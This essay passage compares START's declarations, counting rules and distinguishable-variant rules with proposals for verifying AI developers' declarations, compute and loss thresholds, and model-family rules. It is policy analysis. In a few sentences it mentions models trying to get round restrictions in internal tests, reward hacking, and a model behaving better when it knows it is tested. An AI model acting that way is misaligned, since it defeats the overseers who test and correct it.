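Bush and Gorbachev announced the main terms on 1 June 1990, in a text available as the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990). The final declarations, which the two sides exchanged in Moscow on 31 July 1991, appear in a collection of START documents that opens with the US State Department's *Agreement on Early Exhibitions of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Apart from the names of the countries, their wording is the same. Each government made these promises for as long as START was in force:

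- Every year it would state the maximum number of nuclear SLCMs it planned to have deployed in each of the next five years.
- None of these numbers would exceed 880.
- The numbers would cover nuclear SLCMs with ranges above 600 kilometres and no other cruise missiles.
- Every year it would also report, in confidence, how many nuclear SLCMs with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometres it had on ships and submarines.
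- It would give the other side a confidential list of the types of ship and submarine that could carry nuclear SLCMs.
- It would not produce or deploy any SLCM with two or more nuclear weapons on board.
- It would keep looking for "mutually acceptable and effective methods of verification".

Each side made its declarations on the understanding that the other would make comparable ones. The first declarations were due the day START took effect, in December 1994.

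The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* explains the reasoning behind each paragraph. The United States wanted the annual numbers to include shorter-range missiles, which could threaten targets on the American coast. Only the Soviet Union had nuclear SLCMs with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometres, and it wanted to keep the 600-kilometre line from SALT II. The confidential reports were the compromise, and the missiles in them did not count towards the 880.

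The lists of ships had to be fairly specific. The United States would name the Los Angeles class, for example, instead of writing "attack submarine". The ban on cruise missiles with multiple warheads was easy to accept, since neither side had one and the United States had no plans to develop one.

### Why 880 constrained nobody

In 1991 the United States had fewer than 880 long-range nuclear SLCMs and did not plan to reach that number. OTA judged that this ceiling of 880 was too high to constrain either side's programme or make its missiles less useful.

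The ceiling also applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines. OTA had worried about a secret stockpile that a navy could load during a crisis, but the declarations let a government openly keep any number of these missiles on shore.

The annual declarations also did not commit a government to its plans. In the State Department's example, the United States might declare in 1992 that it planned to deploy 300 missiles in 1994, then raise or lower that number in its 1993 declaration. Each government would promise only that its deployments "will not exceed" the number it gave. A government that wanted to reveal nothing could therefore declare 880 every year without breaking its promise.

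### Politically binding

These promises were "politically binding", which, according to the State Department's analysis, meant that international law did not govern them. A legally binding commitment obliges each side to comply and gives the other side a right under international law to enforce compliance. International law sets no rules for complying with a political commitment, changing it or leaving it, so a government can leave without legal penalty. Until it leaves, it has given its word and can expect "an appropriate political response" if it breaks that promise. The analysis does not specify the response, which could presumably range from a diplomatic complaint to deploying more missiles.

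This arrangement suited American officials because a political promise let them accept a numerical limit while still maintaining that SLCMs were not strategic weapons and that limits on them could not be verified.

It also avoided a vote in the Senate. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act barred the executive branch from any action that would "obligate" the United States to limit its armed forces, except through a treaty or an act of Congress. The State Department reasoned that a promise with no legal force did not obligate the country under the Act. The Senate received the declarations for information only.

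Moscow got the promise to keep looking for verification methods. In its analysis, the State Department said this meant that Washington would reassess its position, but not necessarily change it, if someone found an effective method. The department added that nobody had found one and that the two sides were not discussing the subject.

A political promise can still influence what governments do. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to SALT II until 1986 without ratifying it. But that treaty limited missile silos, which satellites could count.

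### A gain in openness or a way round a dispute

OTA reported that American analysts disagreed about the declarations. Some saw them as a way to conceal unresolved differences that would otherwise have prevented a START agreement. Others thought they were useful because they would remove some of the secrecy around the Soviet SLCM programme.

The sceptics have the better case on the annual numbers, since the ceiling was too high to constrain either side and a maximum reveals little about actual deployments. The confidential reports are better evidence for the other view. They had to give the number of shorter-range missiles deployed, and because only the Soviet Union had any, all the new information would go to Washington. Each navy would also learn from the lists of ship classes which of the other's vessels to watch.

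Neither side could reliably check the other's declarations. Counting launchers by satellite would have given only a very loose upper limit. One common American launcher had 61 cells, and each cell could hold a Tomahawk or some other missile. Fifteen of these launchers could in theory have held 915 nuclear Tomahawks, more than the ceiling allowed, although nuclear missiles typically made up a very small fraction of the cruise missiles on a ship.

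A declaration of zero is easier to disprove, because one nuclear missile on one ship would contradict it. After the withdrawals announced in the autumn of 1991, the State Department expected both sides to declare zero.

For the missiles and bombers that START did limit, the two governments had to exchange full data every six months, including numbers, locations and site diagrams, and report changes soon after they happened. They also sent inspectors to check, with the United States carrying out 335 inspections and Russia 243 in the treaty's first seven years, according to the Arms Control Association.

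### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. A declaration that is incorrect or incomplete can mislead.

Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let it inspect. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that for about 20 years inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites, one site at a time. They looked for undeclared production at the sites they visited, but not elsewhere in the country. This approach missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which was discovered in 1991.

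The agency then began to assess each country as a whole. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. Some governments objected that nobody can prove a negative. The agency agreed that it could never be certain, but it could look for signs of undeclared work. By 2003 it had looked for signs that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme and found none, and it correctly concluded with high confidence that Iraq had not done so.

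Completeness is still much harder to establish than correctness. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 countries had both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material or activities.

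The extra work can reduce the need for routine inspections. If the agency is satisfied that a country has no secret plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, it can worry less about used fuel going missing. In Rockwood's example, inspectors could then visit a power reactor once a year instead of four times.

The SLCM declarations could have been correct and complete and still omitted hundreds of nuclear missiles, because neither government had to declare the ones on shore. Even perfect inspectors could not have fixed this. Anyone drafting a declaration for AI also has to decide what it should cover. A list of the models a company offers to the public, for example, would leave out those it uses only internally.

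### What AI developers have to declare

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced general-purpose models, a category that depends partly on training computation. It must also assess and reduce the model's serious risks. The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. The Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the office spent the year from August 2025 collecting information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that these would remain its first choice.

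Since 2 August 2026 it has also had formal powers to demand information, obtain access to models for testing, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No one had comparable powers over the SLCM declarations.

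These powers are more useful for checking whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete. The AI Office can check a company's risk assessment by asking for the model and running its own tests, but if the company never mentions a model it uses only internally, the office first has to learn that the model exists. It may also have too few staff to look. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones rival governments would most want to know about.

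Ordinary users can check some of the Act's other declarations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that chatbots must now tell people they are talking to an AI, and that AI-generated content must carry marks that software can read. Anyone can open a chatbot and see whether it complies. Finding AI-generated images that lack the mark is harder, because the mark is what would identify them as AI-generated.

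California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours to report an incident. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. But California's law does not require an outside audit, so the attorney general would usually need a leak, a whistleblower or a visible accident to know that a report was false.

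### Who checks a safety report

Developers also publish safety reports, often called system cards or risk reports, which describe the tests they ran and the dangers they found. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on a public model, but they can check what happened inside the company only if the company lets them in.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did give METR access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used that data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. It also reviewed the company's August risk report and concluded that the report had understated how much progress had sped up. Readers of the August report could not have discovered this themselves, and they still cannot examine much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could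 help other developers move faster. The check worked, but it depended on the company's permission, and the public has to trust METR about the evidence it cannot see.

Bills before the US Congress would give this job to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a false declaration might be discovered before the public could use the model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This is the closest of these proposals to the permanent American post at Votkinsk, although most of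 the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

All of these declarations go from companies to governments or to the public. The SLCM declarations went from one government to another, and the closest current proposal to them is Britain's "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Governments have not yet agreed who would carry out the checks or whether they would extend to military models. G20 leaders normally make political commitments rather than treaties, so the compact might well be politically binding, like the 1991 SLCM declarations.

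### Checking a declaration against chips and electricity

A declaration is more useful to inspectors if it has to match records that the declarer does not control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks, much as the IAEA does. Inspectors first check whether the developer has accurately declared its uses of computing, then look for undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. The paper covers only large projects, which use thousands of AI chips for several months.

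Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month, the chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours of computing. The company declares that it used 5 million chip-hours to train a model and 1 million to answer users' questions. That leaves 1.2 million chip-hours, enough to run every chip for five days. The company says the chips were idle for those hours. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so inspectors can check this claim against power meter readings. If the building drew close to full power all month, the readings would cast doubt on the claim.

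A careful cheater would avoid such a gap by exaggerating the declared work. If the training run needed only 4 million chip-hours, the company could declare 5 million and use the other million for something else, and the meters would still match the declaration. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how much computing the declared run should have taken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests rerunning parts of the declared work on chips that both sides guard, and estimating how much power an efficient version would use. Its list of unsolved research problems includes both making these estimates and detecting programs designed to fool a partial rerun.

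Inspectors can also compare the number of chips a company declares with the number that manufacturers say they sold to it. If the company rents its chips, inspectors can check the cloud provider's bills. These comparisons are good at exposing large omissions, but they don't work for chips that have changed hands without paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million frontier chips to remain unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 data centres like the one in this example.

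Other declarations need other evidence. The table shows what inspectors could compare with each kind.

| What a developer declares | What inspectors could compare it with | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips it owns | Sales records, satellite images, power supply | Smuggled or resold chips at small sites |
| How much computing a training run used | Power meters, a partial rerun | Other work hidden inside an exaggerated total |
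| That it has notified every large model | Total computing at its known sites | Models trained at hidden sites, or copied and altered later |
| That a model lacks a dangerous capability | Their own tests of the model | Capabilities that better elicitation would reveal |
| That it has reported every serious incident | Accounts from users, victims and staff | Incidents that only a few insiders know about |
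| What it plans to build or release | What it does later | A change of plan before anything is visible |

The first three rows are better than anything available under the SLCM declarations, but the last row is the same for both. The Soviet Union could not have checked an American statement about deployments five years ahead, because those deployments had not happened and the United States could revise the number.

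Incident reports depend most heavily on trust. If a model tries to get round its restrictions during an internal test, no satellite or power meter will record it, and the only witnesses may be a few employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore includes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among its six layers. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and have precedents, so governments could set them up soon. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They are also weaker when the government itself is breaking the rules, because it can punish whistleblowers.

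## Counting rules: limiting what can be seen instead of what matters

START's negotiators settled for unchecked declarations of nuclear SLCMs, but they set binding limits on ballistic missiles and bombers. Nobody could see from outside how many warheads these carried either, so the negotiators used attribution rules, which assign each visible platform a fixed number of weapons, whatever it carries. Satellites can count silos, submarines and large aircraft, and multiplying those counts by the assigned numbers gives the warhead total for treaty purposes.

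Governments have taken a similar shortcut with AI. They can't see a model's capability, so they have written several laws that count the computation its developer used to train it. Both shortcuts work only while the counted quantity roughly tracks the dangerous one.

### Counting missiles by type

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles but did not limit warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then fitted missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. An American Minuteman III carried three and a Soviet SS-18 up to ten, but a silo counted as one launcher whichever missile it held.

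SALT II therefore added a separate ceiling of 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with multiple warheads. To apply it, each side had to know which of the other's missiles had them, but satellites can't see inside a missile's nose, so the negotiators counted missiles by type. Once a country had tested a missile type with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if it carried only one. A similar rule covered launchers. Near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, the Soviet Union kept single-warhead SS-11s and multiple-warhead SS-19s in silos that looked much alike, and it agreed to count all of those silos towards the 1,200.

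The type rule depended on flight tests. A cheater could hardly skip them, because no military would rely on a missile that released several warheads in space without having seen the mechanism work. Hiding them was also hard, because the other side could watch the warheads separate on radar. The rule could err only against the missile's owner, who might have to count a single-warhead missile as one that carried several.

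START extended the idea by assigning a number of warheads to each missile type. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *START I*, the treaty banned tests with more warheads than the assigned number. A country could lower the number for a type by removing warheads, but only for three existing types and by no more than 1,250 warheads total. Without those limits, a country could have claimed large reductions and later put the warheads back.

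### The bomber discount

Bombers needed a different rule because crews can load and unload them in hours, so an inspection would show only what an aircraft carried that day. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs counted as 10 warheads, although the treaty allowed it to carry 20. The Soviet Union got a similar allowance for more aircraft.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
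|---|---|---|
| Bombers that counted at the fixed rate | 150 | 180 |
| Warheads counted for each | 10 | 8 |
| Most ALCMs allowed on each | 20 | 16 |
| Total counted | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| Total these bombers could carry | 3,000 | 2,880 |

A country could therefore have more than 7,000 warheads and still meet the treaty's limit of 6,000. If the United States had all 150 discounted bombers, it could still put 4,500 warheads on its missiles, for a real total of up to 7,500. The Soviet Union could have had up to 7,440. Each bomber beyond the first 150 American or 180 Soviet ones counted as the number of ALCMs it could actually carry. NTI adds that a bomber without long-range nuclear ALCMs counted as one warhead, and that some Soviet bombers counted as eight even though they could carry only six missiles.

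The discount was partly deliberate. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and have to get past air defences, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack, so both governments could tolerate some extra missiles on them. The discount also gave each side a reason to fill its bombers, since the 11th to 20th missiles on an American aircraft didn't count toward the treaty's limit. But the real number could be at most twice the official count, and military planners could allow for that.

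### Launchers that also fire other weapons

OTA considered whether rules like these could work for SLCMs. The simplest would have limited the number of launchers able to fire them. Satellites could have counted the launchers on surface ships much as they already counted missile hatches on submarines. The limit would also have made a secret stockpile less useful, because a navy can't fire missiles it has nowhere to load. The launchers built into American warships had a small crane that could reload Standard air-defence missiles at sea, but not Tomahawks.

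Counting launchers failed because the launchers also fired other weapons. The Navy's 61-cell launcher also held Standard missiles, and the Navy could adapt it for anti-submarine rockets. Submarines fired Tomahawks through the same tubes as torpedoes. Some Los Angeles-class submarines had 12 vertical tubes for Tomahawks alone, but counting those tubes would have missed any Tomahawks the same submarines carried for their torpedo tubes.

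A treaty that allowed each navy 305 cells would hold nuclear SLCMs to about 300, but it would also leave the US Navy with five of its 61-cell launchers to defend the whole fleet. A limit of 6,100 cells would let the fleet do its other work, but it would also permit 6,100 nuclear missiles. OTA found no level that avoided both problems.

It treated hidden launchers as a smaller concern because putting extra ones below deck would be dangerous and awkward. A crew might instead fire missiles from makeshift launchers, since the sealed canisters needed little outside support. Analysts could dismiss this as something no navy would do, or argue that a determined cheater would do it anyway.

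An attribution rule would have left launchers unrestricted and assigned each class of ship or submarine a number of nuclear SLCMs. OTA saw that this number would be hard to choose, because nuclear missiles were usually a very small part of a ship's load and the load varied with its mission. If the treaty had assigned eight to every vessel that could fire Tomahawks, the total would have been 720 for the roughly 90 American vessels that OTA counted, and 1,512 for the 189 that the Navy planned, even if the Navy added no nuclear missiles. Under a shared ceiling, the Navy would have had to give up real warheads elsewhere to build destroyers for hunting submarines. A ship with one full 61-cell launcher could also have carried more than seven times its assigned number, compared with twice for a bomber.

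The governments would also have had to decide whether a ship could carry more SLCMs than the number attributed to it. If it could, each side would only have had to count the other's ships. If the number was a maximum, inspectors would have had to go aboard, which the rule was meant to avoid. OTA concluded that attribution could bring SLCMs into a formal treaty without much monitoring, but that satellites alone could not confirm compliance with certainty.

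### Training computation as the thing to count

Counting rules for AI models use the number of arithmetic operations in training, usually called floating-point operations or FLOPs. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them need 29 days for 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days for 10²⁶.

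Ansari gives three reasons why governments like this measure. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict the chips, and the total can be expressed as a number. Data, algorithms and finished models don't share these properties.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and puts extra duties on its developer. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶. A 2023 US executive order also required reports on networked clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could carry out 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

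Much as START did with bombers, the EU rule attributes a capability to every model above a visible threshold, whatever the model can do. Bombers were easier to count than AI models, though. Ansari found that governments in the EU, the United States and Britain relied on developers' own figures and had no independent way to check them.

Outsiders' estimates of the compute used for AI models can be far off. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs while objecting that a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some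 that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and that public estimates were typically too high.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure reportedly includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic had not reached it by leaving those out. "Most" still allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10²⁶. He guessed at three times that for Fable 5. If he is right, the American thresholds cover Anthropic's biggest models but miss many of the others.

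Anthropic itself has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expected this threshold to cover more Claude models than rivals' models, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If two developers have equally capable models, the one that trains more efficiently is more likely to fall below the threshold, which is an odd property for a safety rule.

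### How quickly the count goes out of date

A threshold stays fixed while developers learn to do more with each operation. To measure this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

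score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent, and α describes how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting all the scores at once puts every model on one scale, including models released years apart. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

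Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching the same capability takes about a sixth as much computation each year as it did the year before. This estimate is towards the slow end of the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cited. The table applies the estimate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, using the chip speed assumed above.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
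|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 32 hours | 13 days |

The model would drop below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. START's bomber discount never exceeded a factor of two in the treaty's 15 years, but at a sixfold change per year, a computation count is wrong by that much in less than five months.

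These figures probably overstate how much a small secret project would gain, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. At about 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer did as well as an LSTM trained with six times as much computation. At 10¹⁷, the advantage was 28 times. Someone training at a much smaller scale than the leading companies would not get the whole sixfold gain, so the entries in the last column of the table may be too short, though they would still get shorter every year.

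More computation doesn't guarantee a better model either. When Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* appeared, xAI's Grok 4 had been pretrained on more data than any other model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Dividing the threshold by six every year would catch more of the dangerous models, but also a growing number of ordinary ones, because developers have been using more computation. Ansari cites an estimate that the amount used to train frontier models doubled about every six months. Both problems are real, and they have led to opposite proposals. Some researchers have recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ to keep pace with this growth, so that it covers only frontier models. Anthropic wants the American threshold lowered to 10²⁵ because capable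 models now fall below it.

Lowering it also makes enforcement harder. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to fail well before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared sites. According to the table, 1,000 chips would be enough to finish in under three months two years from now, and a site of that size is already hard to find.

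### Distillation and computation at run time

A developer can also stay below the threshold by using a model someone else already trained. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher has 500 billion weights and took 10²⁶ operations to train. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so producing a trillion tokens of worked solutions takes 10²⁴ operations. Training a student with 20 billion weights on them takes another 1.2 × 10²³.

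The student's own training used about one-eightieth of the compute in the EU threshold. Even if the law also counted the compute used to write the solutions, the total would be about one-ninth of the threshold. The student would rarely equal its teacher at everything, but a treaty on dangerous capabilities would cover a few subjects, and a developer could choose training material to match. A stricter rule could add the teacher's 10²⁶ operations to the student's total. Regulators would then have to decide how much training on another model's output triggers the rule, since the web is full of AI-written text and almost any new model learns from some of it.

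After training, users can use more computation on each answer. For a model with 100 billion weights, a 500-token reply takes about 10¹⁴ operations. If the user lets the model reason for 50,000 tokens on each of 100 attempts and keeps the best result, the total rises ten-thousandfold to 10¹⁸. The extra attempts can raise the success rate, as they do in capability tests, but the training total includes none of this computation. A regulator can't add it in advance, because users decide how much to use.

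OpenAI's models show how much can change after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure the result of pretraining by its loss, a score for prediction errors where lower is better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's paper, reports almost the same loss for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. On Anthropic's internal capability index, a version of the scale that Ho and colleagues developed, the models scored 127, 142.5 and 149. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The scores don't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer reasoning.

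### Counting prediction errors instead

If computation is a poor guide to capability, governments or companies could base limits on something closer to capability. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

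A loss threshold has advantages over a computation threshold. Loss falls when algorithms improve, so developers couldn't stay within the limit just by training more efficiently. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it can still distinguish between models that answer every question on a benchmark correctly.

Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but argued against basing a limit on it. GPT-4.5 and o3 support his argument. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index against 149 for o3. A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Ho and colleagues' scale also ranks o3 higher. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as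 fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores had not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

Developers could also make a model's loss look worse than it is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training and adding secondary training goals. A company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't choose a model for its loss, whereas making a model score badly on capability tests means either selling a worse product or lying. A bomber's owner had no similar option, because repainting a bomber doesn't change its size.

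Kaplan's last objection recalls SALT I, under which the superpowers limited launchers but put more warheads on each missile. He expects that if companies limited pretraining, they would use more reinforcement learning on smaller models. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he gave misbehaviour scores for four recent Claude models, which fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan called this preliminary, and it is weak support for so large a claim. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour.

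### A type rule for model families

Another approach, drawn from SALT II, is to treat every model in a family as having the highest capability that any member has shown. This would make capability tests more useful, because a success with one variant would count for the whole family. A developer could not escape the result by fine-tuning the model and presenting it as new.

The Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 are a good test case. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a pretraining loss of about 0.279, and they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. Ho and colleagues used public benchmarks to score them at 1.81, 1.97 and 2.22, a rise equal to about 40 percent of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Suppose the three models shared the same pretrained weights, which their similar losses suggest but don't prove, and a treaty set its limit at 2.1. Versions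 3.5 and 3.6 would have been legal when they came out, but the release of version 3.7 in February 2025 would have made them both illegal.

That result is harsh but defensible, because someone with the weights of version 3.5 might be able to do something similar to whatever Anthropic did to turn the pretrained model into version 3.7. The rule would count the older model as what it could become, much as SALT II counted a single-warhead missile as carrying all the warheads its owner could fit. Anthropic could have withdrawn the older versions because it had never published their weights, but a developer could not withdraw a model after letting the public download it.

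Much depends on how the treaty defines a family. If it went by brand name, Haiku 5.5 would be counted as equal in capability to Opus 5.5, although it started from a smaller and weaker pretrained model. That would forbid cheap, limited models because they share a brand with expensive, more capable ones. Shared pretrained weights are a better test, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can turn one model into another that started from the same weights. Planted fingerprints would be more useful for this test than as tags of approval, since an inspector would only need them to show which pretrained model a model came from, although a determined government could still defeat them.

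A student model produced by distillation would fall outside this definition because it has its own weights. Extending the family to include students would fix this, but negotiators would again have to decide how much copying counts. They might settle for including any model whose developer deliberately trained it on another model's answers, and accept that they could seldom prove a developer had done so.

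The treaty would also need a separate rating for each forbidden capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one involving images. A model family's overall score could therefore be a poor predictor of its skill at breaking into networks or at virology.

Some owners would want to lower a model's rating, for instance after removing dangerous knowledge from it. START's limits on removing warheads suggest caution. A removal should lower the rating only if testers with a large budget for fine-tuning fail to restore the capability, and even then someone else might be able to restore it.

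The larger problem is that a type rule discourages testing, since a developer that never tests its models for a forbidden skill never raises the family's rating. Soviet engineers had to run the tests that would count against their missiles, because they needed to know that the warheads would separate, but an AI company can sell a model for years without finding out whether the model could help design a pathogen. Outsiders would therefore have to do the testing, and any demonstration of a forbidden skill would have to count, including one by a stranger who had downloaded the weights.

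They would also need access to models the public has never seen. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 175.8 on its index, slightly above the 174.6 of Fable 5.1, which it released that month. Outsiders learned of the internal model in December, when Kaplan published the scores. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors with access similar to an employee's and could test such models before release.

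## Building permitted variants that can be told apart and not converted

A type rule counts the harmless version of a weapon as the dangerous one, which gives the owner a reason to make the two look different. Since SALT II, treaties have used that incentive by requiring the owner to build in a difference between variants and show it, so that inspectors don't have to find one. This works reasonably well for telling variants apart. It is much harder to stop the owner from later converting a permitted variant into a forbidden one, and in START the United States refused to accept a rule against such conversions for its cruise missiles.

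### Differences that come with the job

SALT II limited heavy bombers, but some aircraft with a bomber's airframe do other work, such as refuelling. Such an aircraft was exempt if it had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The differences had to be visible to the other side and affect what the aircraft could do. A red stripe would have been easy to see but worthless as evidence, because a working bomber could be painted the same way. A missing bomb bay would have been much better evidence. SALT II applied the same idea to aircraft that might carry cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres.

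Lowenthal (1982) wrote in *The START Proposal* that SALT II used such planned differences, along with counting rules, to begin limiting kinds of weapons as well as their numbers.

### START's rule for air-launched missiles

START left SLCMs out but covered the air-launched version of the same problem. Both sides' bombers carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and either side might want conventional ones too. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, if a country had flight-tested a long-range type from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988, every missile of that type counted as nuclear, whatever warhead it carried. A later type could count as conventional only if it had no nuclear warhead and was "distinguishable" from the nuclear types. Otherwise it counted as nuclear too.

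Any ambiguity therefore counted against the missile's owner. A country that built a conventional missile that could not be told apart from its nuclear ones would have had to count the bombers that carried it as nuclear cruise missile carriers, with eight or ten warheads for each bomber.

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, "distinguishable" items had to differ in a way that affected their function. If that difference was internal, the owner had to add an external one, which had to be visible to inspectors but not necessarily to satellites. Owners chose the distinguishing features of their bombers, and each side would notify the other of those of a new conventional missile. A government that found the features unconvincing could complain to the treaty's joint commission.

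The same document shows how American negotiators kept the sea-launched Tomahawk from counting as an air-launched cruise missile. The treaty applied that term only to types that a country had tested from an aircraft, or deployed on a bomber, after 31 December 1986. The United States chose that date because it had tested the Tomahawk from an aircraft before then.

### How an exhibition worked

A country with a new conventional missile had to exhibit it. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Inspection Protocol* gives the procedure:

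1. The hosts told the inspectors which features distinguished the missile from each nuclear type, pointed them out in pictures and drawings, and handed over photographs.
2. If the missile was in a container, the inspectors measured the container. The hosts then took the missile out. The inspectors could not watch, but the hosts had to do it in a way that left no doubt that it was the same missile.
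3. The inspectors measured the distinguishing features at points the hosts chose. The hosts could cover everything else.
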